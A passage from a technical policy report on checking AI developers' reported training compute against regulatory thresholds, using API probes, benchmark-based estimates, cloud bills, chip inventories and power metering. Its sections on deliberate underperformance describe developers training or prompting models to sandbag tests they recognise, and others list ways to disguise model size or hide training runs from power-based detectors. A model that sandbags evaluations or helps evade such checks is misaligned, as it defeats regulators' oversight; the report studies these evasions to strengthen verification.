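| Size from factual recall, active share and tokens assumed | 0.46 | 5.6 | 22 |
| The same, with the error factor of 5.7 for size from the reanalysis | 0.58 | 9 | 50 |
| Active share or token count known from a trusted source | 0.38 | 4.3 | 13 |
| Both known from trusted sources | 0.29 | 3 | 7 |

If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion total parameters, of which 7% are active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its estimated training compute is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. An error factor of 5.6 in either direction gives a range of 7 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the EU and the Californian thresholds.

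The check would still catch a very large lie. If a developer reported a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP as just under 10^25, the check would have about a 98% chance of flagging it. The chance would be about 35% for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B reported as just under 10^25, and about 45% for a run of 5 × 10^26 reported as just under 10^26.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume normal errors and a mixture-of-experts model. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, and an inspector who knew its exact size but assumed that 7% of it was active would estimate 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 11 times too low. The error is larger for Llama 4 Scout. Its size estimated from factual recall is 18 billion parameters, which gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP under the standard assumptions. The true figure is 4.1 × 10^24, about 27 times as high, because Scout has more parameters than estimated, uses an unusually high share of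 them at once and was trained on twice the assumed number of tokens. Under the error budget, an underestimate that large should happen for about one model in a thousand.

### When the provider controls what the API shows

An inspector can't be sure which model is behind an API. Li cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights. One common reason for such differences is quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. Quantisation doesn't change the training compute, but it makes the model faster, so an inspector could think the model is smaller than it is. Another study Li cites found that tests that look only at the text of the answers miss quantisation about half the time.

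A provider may also route some queries to a smaller model to save money. Suppose a large model would score 80% on the factual questions and a small one 60%, and the provider sends half the questions to each. The inspector would measure 70% and underestimate the large model by a factor of about 4. Asking the same questions at different times and through different accounts could reveal the mixture, but only if the routing varies between attempts.

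None of this requires any intent to deceive. A provider that has understated its training compute has a reason to go further and make the model look small, and the studies mostly don't test for that. Nikolić explicitly assumes that providers aren't trying to hide the signal, and makes no claim that the method would survive if they were. Each of the signals is easy to weaken:

- **Output probabilities:** The provider can round them or add noise, which hides the weaker patterns and makes the network look narrower.
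- **Response times:** It can delay answers to short prompts, so that the time grows less with length and the model seems to have fewer layers.
- **Factual questions:** It can train the model to say "I don't know" more often.
- **Famous books:** It can train the model not to continue them, and give copyright as the reason.
- **Price and speed:** It can charge less or use more chips.

Many of these measures look like ordinary business decisions. For example, a cautious refusal policy reduces false answers, and adding noise to the reported probabilities protects trade secrets. An inspector who noticed one would struggle to prove that the provider meant to mislead.

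Making a model look larger is harder than making it look smaller, because it can't recall facts it hasn't stored unless the provider lets it search for them. A high estimate is therefore much better evidence than a low one. If an API check gives an estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a model reported at 8 × 10^24, the AI Office has good reason to demand the weights and training records, although honestly reported models such as Nemotron-70B can also look several times too large. If the estimate is 2 × 10^24 instead, the report may still be false, so the result doesn't clear the developer.

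The inspector can make deception harder by buying access through ordinary customer accounts, so that the provider can't easily single out the test queries. The inspector can also write new factual questions for each inspection, which Li says takes a few hours of computing. New questions would work against a provider that had trained its model to fail the published ones, but not against one that had made the model more reluctant to answer obscure questions in general.

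## Estimate compute from what the model can do

An inspector can also estimate training compute from the model's scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, without using its size or token count. This requires only API access, and developers publish many of the scores themselves. Epoch AI has used the method on several models and tested it on others whose compute is public, where its estimates had an error factor of about 5. But those were language models from 2024, and developers have since learned to get much higher scores from the same compute.

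### From test scores to FLOP

Epoch AI's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for the model under inspection and for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that relates the known models' scores to their training compute.
3. Read each curve backwards to find the compute at which it reaches the inspected model's score.
4. Take the median of these results across all the benchmarks.

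The curve is a sigmoid, an S shape that is flat at the bottom, where models fail nearly every question, and flat again at the top, where they answer nearly all of them correctly. In its simplest form,

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

where s is the score as a share of the maximum, x is log10 C, b is the value of x at which models score 50%, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. Solving for x gives

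x = b + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

Suppose that models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 50% on some benchmark, so b is 25, and that a is 1.5. A model that scores 65% then has x = 25.41, or about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If four other benchmarks gave estimates of 8 × 10^24, 1.9 × 10^25, 3.5 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the median of all five would still be 2.6 × 10^25.

Scores at the flat ends of the curve are nearly useless for estimating compute. On the same benchmark, one extra percentage point raises the estimate by 6% if the model scores 50%, but by over 40% if it scores 95%. The inspector therefore needs benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and has to replace them as models improve.

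The choice of known models matters as much as the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI used only models that scored at least as well as a Llama 3 model with the same compute would have. Including older, less efficient models would have shifted the curves towards higher compute and made every estimate too high. Epoch AI also warns against using compute figures estimated from benchmark scores to study how scores relate to compute. An inspector therefore can't calibrate on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute figures were estimated that way, and is left with mostly open models.

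A single benchmark gives a poor estimate of training compute. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI found that above 10^24 FLOP, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, but individual models can be far from this trend.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
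| DBRX | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

DeepSeek-V2 scored nine points higher than GPT-4. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, an inspector would conclude that DeepSeek-V2 took 5.6 times as much compute as GPT-4, but GPT-4 actually took about 21 times as much as DeepSeek-V2. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored seven points apart, which implies a 3.8-fold difference in compute, but Epoch AI lists the same compute for both. Scores also vary when the test is repeated on one model. The standard error for Llama 3.1 405B is about three points, which changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8.

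### How far off the estimates were

Epoch AI tested the full procedure by leaving out one model with known compute, fitting the curves to the rest and estimating the omitted model's compute. It also left out the whole Llama 3 family, which is a harder test because the curves are then fitted without any other model from the same family.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
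|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Across all its data, Epoch AI's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Five models in the table have true values below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the method put two of them, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, above it. An inspector who checked only whether the estimate exceeded the threshold would have wrongly suspected both developers.

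The validation figures give two estimates of σ. The average error is a factor of 2.2, or 0.34 in log10 units. In a normal distribution, the average distance from the centre is 0.80σ, so σ is about 0.43. The 90% range describes the size of the error regardless of direction, so its upper end, a factor of 5.0 or 0.70 in log10 units, should lie 1.96σ from the centre. This gives a σ of about 0.36. With these two values, the alarm line is between 4 and 5, and the smallest reliably detectable understatement is between 11-fold and 18-fold, similar to the result for an inspector who has the weights but no trusted token count.

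These values rest on only seven estimates in the table, covering six models that three developers released in 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B appears twice). If the inspector estimated σ from seven results alone, the small-sample correction would raise the alarm line from 5 to between 6 and 7. The errors may not centre on zero, since five of the seven estimates are too high and the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.4.

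The Llama rows also show that the method can be better at ranking models by compute than at estimating how much compute each one used. It puts the three models in the right order, but its estimate for the 405B model is only 2.3 times its estimate for the 70B model, whereas the true ratio is 6.

### How the method served in a real search

To compile its list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI used benchmark scores both to find candidates and to estimate their compute. It reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware for such a run, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. It also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be over the threshold, such as the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2. For Chinese models, it searched Chinese leaderboards for any that outscored models known to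 be just under the threshold.

Epoch AI calculated seven of the 33 estimates directly from parameter counts and dataset sizes that developers had disclosed. For other models, including Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. These three estimates lie between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and each could be wrong by a factor of 5, so the scores alone could not show that any of the three models was over the threshold. Other evidence helped, such as a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is about what a run of that size costs.

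Of the 55 models that were or might have been above the threshold, Epoch AI couldn't tell for 22, or two in five, even though its specialists combined benchmark scores with everything else they knew. Video models were harder to judge because developers rarely report scores on the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to compare them with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It listed OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 as above the threshold because viewers preferred their output and both companies had more computing power.

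Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the counts to June 2025 and says developers announced about two models above the threshold each month during 2024. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a later count. If the 2024 pace had merely continued, the total would be about 70 by December 2026.

### Reasoning models look larger than they are

Epoch AI's list gives no training compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Epoch AI declined to estimate their training compute from scores because these models use extra compute while answering, which improves their results without more training.

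Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later estimated how large the error would be. It fitted sigmoids to OpenAI's GPT models and found that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its actual training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. But the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were built on.

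When reasoning training adds 20% to a model's training compute but raises its apparent compute tenfold, the model seems to have used 8.3 times as much compute as it did. If an inspector calibrated the curves on ordinary models and flagged any estimate more than 5 times the reported compute, they would flag about 70% of honest reports for such reasoning models.

Switching off extended reasoning removes only part of the bias. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without it, so Epoch AI used the model to separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer answers, and found that each accounted for roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. With a tenfold total gain, the compute estimate would still be about three times too high when the model answered immediately.

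The inspector could instead choose benchmarks on which reasoning doesn't help. About a tenth of those that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. One is GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where someone took a photograph. However, the median of a few unusual benchmarks would be less reliable, and nobody has validated compute estimates based on them.

Calibrating on other reasoning models would be better, but few developers disclose how much compute they used to train them. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about the methods and compute behind a reasoning model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of why some models outperform others, excluded ten reasoning models because its data didn't include the compute they used while answering. The few existing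 figures also vary widely. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, although DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks.

The 20% figure applies to early reasoning models and is probably too low for current ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that the cost of effective post-training was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. If a developer doubles its training compute to get a tenfold gain, the model appears to have used five times its actual compute, rather than eight. The inspector wouldn't know which correction to apply without the developer's breakdown of its compute.

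### Old calibration models make new ones look too large

Developers also keep finding better algorithms and data, so a newer model needs less compute to reach the same score. Epoch AI gave this as its reason for not estimating the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models whose compute it had estimated from scores. An estimate based on Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores would probably have been too high.

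Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model, and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is higher for developers who use their compute more efficiently. Comparing models of different sizes within each Llama family, where Meta had used the same methods and data, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year, or e^(0.297/0.168).

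That rate is very uncertain, and could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family supplies k. The central estimate was 9 for the models that used compute most efficiently, rather than the most capable ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, found published pre-training estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, Anson Ho, guessed 10 once post-training was included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

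If the inspector's known models are all a year older than the inspected one, the estimate will be too high by a year's efficiency gain. The next table shows the effect for a model whose developer honestly reports a training compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Chance of a false flag at an alarm line of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^24 | 5% |
| 2 | 6 × 10^24 | 17% |
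| 6 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 57% |
| 10 | 3 × 10^25 | 76% |
| 50 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 99% |

At Ho and colleagues' central rate, the estimate would put the model over the EU threshold, and the inspector would flag more than half of honest reports.

The inspector can divide the estimate by the expected gain, but the uncertainty in that gain then becomes part of the error. Ho's 80% interval corresponds to a σ of 0.55 for one year. Combined with 0.42 for the original method (an error factor of 5), the total is

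σ = √(0.42² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.69

This gives an error factor of about 14 and raises the smallest reliably detectable understatement to about 100-fold. If the known models were only six months older, the error factor would be about 7 and the smallest reliably detectable understatement about 30-fold. An agency can't average this error out by checking more models, because a wrong guess about the yearly gain shifts every estimate in the same direction.

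Recent models with known compute would help, and most of those are open. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in capability. When a leading closed model comes out, the inspector may therefore have no open model that scores as well, and would have to extend the curves beyond the data. A comparable open model may arrive about four months later, but its developer will have had four more months to improve its methods. The bias then reverses, and the inspector would underestimate the closed model's compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, the estimate would be about half the true figure.

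Developers also differ at any one time in how much compute they need to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, a capability score of 2.09. Two models from that summer have higher scores: xAI's Grok 4 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. With k at 0.168, these scores imply that Grok 4 took 12 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 took 28 times as much. The result for Grok 4 is reasonable, because Epoch AI's estimates put the true ratio at about 8. But OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so the result for GPT-5 is too high by a factor of more than 28.

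Much of that error comes from reasoning, but Grok 4 is a reasoning model too. Transformer reports that some observers think xAI relied on scale and lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. A less efficient developer's model is less capable than competitors' models trained with the same compute, so it appears to have used less compute than it did. If the inspector calibrated on efficient models, the estimate for a model like Grok 4 could be too low, and a report that understated its compute would be more likely to pass.

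### Distillation and training for the test

A model distilled from a teacher model can score far higher than its own training compute would suggest. The legal total leaves out the teacher's training compute, so an accurate report for the distilled model can look like a large understatement.

Epoch AI examined models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 49.1%, about the same as GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/45 as much. Reasoning also accounts for some of this gap, since the small model learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

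Distillation saves less compute across a wide range of tasks than on MATH alone, where the saving was several orders of magnitude. Ho, who also wrote this analysis, thinks distillation probably reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities by a factor of several, and doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it in general. Distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. An inspector who suspects distillation should therefore give less weight to mathematics and more to factual recall, and compare the two. A model that looks ten times larger in mathematics than in factual recall probably was distilled or had intensive reasoning training.

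Developers can also train a model on material that closely resembles the benchmarks, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data by accident. Both raise the model's scores and therefore the compute estimate. An honest developer could be flagged as a result, but a higher estimate doesn't help a developer who is underreporting compute.

### Deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants to hide a large training run has to make the model score worse on benchmarks. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can train or prompt a model to do this, which researchers call sandbagging. They also warn that the model an inspector tests may differ from the one customers use.

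A developer can sometimes make a model look like it was trained with less compute by slightly lowering its benchmark scores. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on GPQA Diamond, and Llama 3.1 70B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 45%. Meta would have had to lower the larger model's score by only six points to make it look, on this benchmark, like a model trained with less compute than the EU threshold. Taking the median estimate across benchmarks makes this harder, because the developer has to lower the scores on about half of them or more. It could do so by training the model to make occasional mistakes or, more simply, by limiting how long it reasons.

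Developers compete on benchmark scores, so a model that did badly everywhere would lose customers. A developer would more likely lower the model's performance only during tests it recognised. The inspector can look for this by comparing the test results with the developer's advertised scores, independent leaderboards and answers obtained through ordinary customer accounts. If the advertised scores are much higher, the inspector should use them for the estimate and ask the developer to explain the difference. These comparisons wouldn't expose a developer that lowered the scores for everyone.

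### Are spot checks of small models realistic?

Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks on models reported as "clearly below the threshold". The regulator doesn't need any trade secrets for these checks, but whether they work depends on how far below the threshold the reported figure is. The next table shows the chance of flagging a model that actually took 10^25 FLOP, for different reported figures. The first two alarm lines come from Epoch AI's validation, and the last applies to known models that are a year old, after correcting for the expected efficiency gain.

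| Reported compute (FLOP) | Understatement | Flagged at an alarm line of 4 | At 5 | At 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 | 41% | 34% | 19% |
| 10^24 | 10 | 86% | 76% | 42% |
| 5 × 10^23 | 20 | 97% | 92% | 59% |
| 10^23 | 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 89% |

The check would miss most false reports of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, even though that figure may seem clearly below the threshold. It is reliable only for reports below about 6 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and only if the known models are of the same generation as the inspected one. If the known models are a year old, the report would have to be around 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission begins to treat models as general-purpose. Erben and colleagues' suggestion is therefore sound for ordinary language models with very low reported compute, as long as the agency keeps its calibration set up to date.

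False alarms are a bigger problem for these small models than the table suggests. Many are distilled, and many now reason before answering, so estimates for honestly reported models will often exceed the alarm line. Even in the 2024 validation, DeepSeek-V2 looked 4.6 times larger than it was, so an alarm line of 4 would have flagged an honest report. Before asking for records, the agency should find out whether the model was distilled and how much reasoning training it received, then repeat the estimate using similar models.

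A low compute estimate is often more informative than a high one. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the model's scores match those of year-old models trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Efficiency gains, reasoning and distillation would all push the estimate up, so the developer is unlikely to have hidden a 10^25 FLOP run unless it trained the model exceptionally inefficiently or deliberately limited the model's performance.

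## Check the bills, the chip inventory and the power records

Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, which leaves records outside the model. A cloud company bills for the chips, their owner lists them in an inventory, and an electricity supplier meters the site. If an inspector knows which chips trained a model and when, they can use these records to estimate its training compute to within a factor of about 2, which is more precise than the weights, the API or test scores usually allow. But most records cover everything the developer ran in a period, so they show only the most compute that any one model could have used.

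### The thresholds in chip-hours, electricity and money

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours.

The power needed to run each chip also includes a share of what the server and building use. Epoch AI multiplies the H100's rated power of 0.7 kilowatts by 1.82 for the rest of the server and 1.08 for cooling and other building loads, which gives about 1.38 kilowatts. Denain and Wu (2026) assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

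| Quantity, at 40% utilisation | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Power draw over those 90 days | 4.4 megawatts | 44 megawatts |
| Electricity | 9.6 gigawatt-hours | 96 gigawatt-hours |
| Rental cost | $10–21 million | $100–210 million |

Newer chips need fewer hours. According to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*, about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips match 750 H100s on the US government's measure of chip performance. That makes a B200 about 2.3 times as fast, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.1 million B200-hours. If a B200 draws 1 kilowatt and has the same overheads as an H100, the run uses about 6 gigawatt-hours. The run costs the same on either chip if a B200 rents for about 2.3 times as much as an H100, or $3.40 to $6.80 an hour.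 An inspector who knows the number of chip-hours but not the type of chip could easily misjudge the training compute by a factor of 2.

| Record | Who holds it | What it measures | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | The cloud company and its customer | Chip-hours, by type of chip | Utilisation, number format, which work the chips did |
| Chip inventory | The owner of the chips | The number of chips available | All of the above, and how many hours the chips ran |
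| Power record | The electricity supplier and the site's operator | Energy used by the whole site | All of the uncertainties of a bill, and the power drawn per chip |

### What a cloud bill shows

Cloud companies already record which hardware each customer requested and for how many hours, because they need this information to bill correctly (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. But the company normally can't see the customer's code or data, so the records don't show what the chips were computing.

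A bill also covers time when the chips were idle. Some customers rent machines on demand, by the second or the hour, while others reserve them for days or months and pay whether they use them or not. To convert chip-hours to FLOP, the inspector has to assume a utilisation rate that accounts for idle time.

The usual 30–50% applies to large, well-run training jobs. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume far less for reinforcement learning (5–20% in their main text, 1–10% in their appendix), since the model spends much of that time generating text. An inspector who knows little about the cluster could reasonably allow 20–60% for pre-training. If the number format is also unknown, the upper end doubles to 120% of the 16-bit peak, because the chip's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

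The next table treats each range as a 90% interval. The last column includes the higher alarm line for the EU's 30% margin.

| What the inspector knows | Share of 16-bit peak | Error factor | Reliably detectable understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format, and that the cluster was well run | 30–50% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Number format only | 20–60% | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 20–120% | 2.4 | 6.4 |

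Even the last row gives a more accurate estimate than the weights with an assumed token count, a method that reliably detects only understatements of about 12-fold or more. A dollar amount gives a less accurate estimate than a list of hours. If the hourly price could be anywhere from $1.50 to $3.00, the error factor in the middle row rises from 1.7 to about 2, and large customers may have negotiated prices outside that range.

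All of these figures assume that the bill covers only one training run, which can be the case if a developer reserves a separate cluster for it. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the cloud company confirms that it reserved 20 million H100-hours for the run. The reported figure would imply a utilisation of 12.5%, and the inspector could reasonably ask why the developer paid for three times as many hours as it should have needed.

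### Finding out who the customer is

A bill is useful only if the inspector can connect it to the developer. A developer could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, or split a run across several accounts. Heim and colleagues compare splitting a run to "structuring", in which criminals break a large payment into small ones so that the bank doesn't report it. They recommend that cloud companies record the speed of the hardware a customer can use as well as the total computing the customer uses, because a developer that trains part of a model with each of several companies may never reach the reporting threshold at any of them.

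To expose hidden customers, "know your customer" rules require banks to verify identities and find out who ultimately owns a company. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. Heim and colleagues think identity checks are feasible for AI because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. But they note that customers can fake much of the ordinary account information, such as addresses and device details.

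The United States now requires some of these checks for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they aren't allowed to buy. Earlier US export controls didn't cover renting, which Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to a 2009 opinion from the bureau that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export.

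Under the new rule, data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from China, Macau and other listed countries. A licence is required if a data centre anywhere in the world uses controlled chips to give such customers more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked data centres that work as one.

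The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a customer just under the limit would need slightly more than a year to reach the EU threshold. The customer could reach it sooner by renting from several data centres that aren't linked. The rule also doesn't cover American or European developers, and its purpose is to control access to chips, not to give other governments the bills. Still, the rule shows that a government that controls the supply of chips can make data centres abroad identify their customers.

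### A chip inventory gives a ceiling

An inventory shows how many chips a developer could have used. Multiplying that number by the available hours, the peak speed and the highest plausible utilisation gives the most compute the developer could have performed. A developer with 500 H100s can't perform 10^25 FLOP in a year on 16-bit numbers, even at 60% utilisation, so an inspector who trusts the inventory can rule out a run that large. (On 8-bit numbers, the same chips could.)

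For the largest developers, the ceiling is far too high to be useful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity five of them were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents. The last two columns below show how long all of that capacity, at 40% utilisation, would take to reach each threshold.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
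|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 4 hours | 44 hours |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6 hours | 58 hours |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 7 hours | 70 hours |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 11 hours | 113 hours |

The table shows that we can learn little about these five developers' training runs from a chip inventory. OpenAI's chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, over 200 times the Californian threshold, though no developer would use all its chips for one run. The estimates are quite good, with error factors of about 1.1 to 1.6, and a perfect count would hardly change the conclusion.

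Epoch AI based its estimates on financial filings, analysts' figures, its own study of large data centres and the power capacity that some developers had disclosed. It had to estimate the computing power each developer uses separately from the hardware it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX owns data centres but rents out part of their capacity, including to Anthropic and Google. An inspector who counted only the chips that Anthropic owns would miss nearly all of its computing power, and one who attributed every chip in SpaceX's data centres to SpaceXAI would count too many. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products.

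### From electricity to chip-hours

An inspector who knows where and when a run took place can divide the site's electricity use by the power per chip to get the chip-hours. At 1.38 kilowatts per chip, 9.6 gigawatt-hours corresponds to 6.9 million H100-hours. The electricity supplier's records are valuable because they don't come from the developer, but they cover everything on the site, not just the run.

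The result depends on how much power the chips draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which an eight-chip H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, below its rated 10.2. At that measured power, the same 9.6 gigawatt-hours would correspond to 8.5 million chip-hours. An inspector who relies on rated power will therefore tend to underestimate the run's chip-hours, which favours the developer. Less efficient cooling has the opposite effect, since the site uses more electricity for the same number of chip-hours.

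The type of chip also affects how much computing power a given amount of electricity can support. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that these supported 103,000 and 1.74 million H100 equivalents. The power per H100 equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1, so an inspector who applied the 2023 ratio to the 2025 capacity would miss over 40% of the computing power.

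If the chip type is known, a factor of 1.2 is a fair allowance for error in the power per chip. Combining this with the factor of 1.7 for utilisation gives an overall error factor of about 1.8, only slightly larger than that for a bill.

An inspector might do better by calculating FLOP directly from power, without assuming a utilisation rate, because a chip draws less power when waiting for data than when computing. Heim and colleagues caution that power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so each type of chip needs its own calibration.

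A small experiment with two Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip, measured how accurately compute can be estimated from power use after calibration. The experimenter ran 88 small training jobs with known FLOP counts, fitted a formula to two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. Using power alone, the median error was 12.9%. A small neural network that also used the length of each job and the amount of data moved reduced it to 10.4%, which corresponds to an error factor of about 1.3 if the errors are roughly normal. When the experimenter designed jobs to fool the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%. In the worst case the estimate was 41% too low, so the true compute was 1.7 times the estimate.

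These results would be good enough for most checks if they held in a real data centre, but conditions there could differ a lot from the tests. Each job had both chips to itself, kept them at least 80% busy and used only 16-bit numbers. The readings also came from the chips' own sensors, which a data centre's operator controls.

### Telling training from serving

A developer whose site used enough electricity for a training run of 10^25 FLOP can say that the chips were answering customers' queries, which doesn't count as training. Power readings can test this claim. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls regularly. Queries arrive at random, so answering them makes power use fluctuate irregularly.

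Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a data centre and tried to detect this rhythm from a single meter for the whole site. The rhythm is hard to detect because its frequency drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested cable can slow the run for seconds or hours, and a detector that looks for a fixed frequency loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows the frequency as it changes. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, and raised a false alarm in 1% of cases where the main job was serving.

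They also tested eight ways of hiding a run. Only one defeated the detector: varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings. Over a whole day, though, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The method didn't slow the chips down, but it made training less effective. In small-scale tests, reaching the same result took 93–267% more compute.

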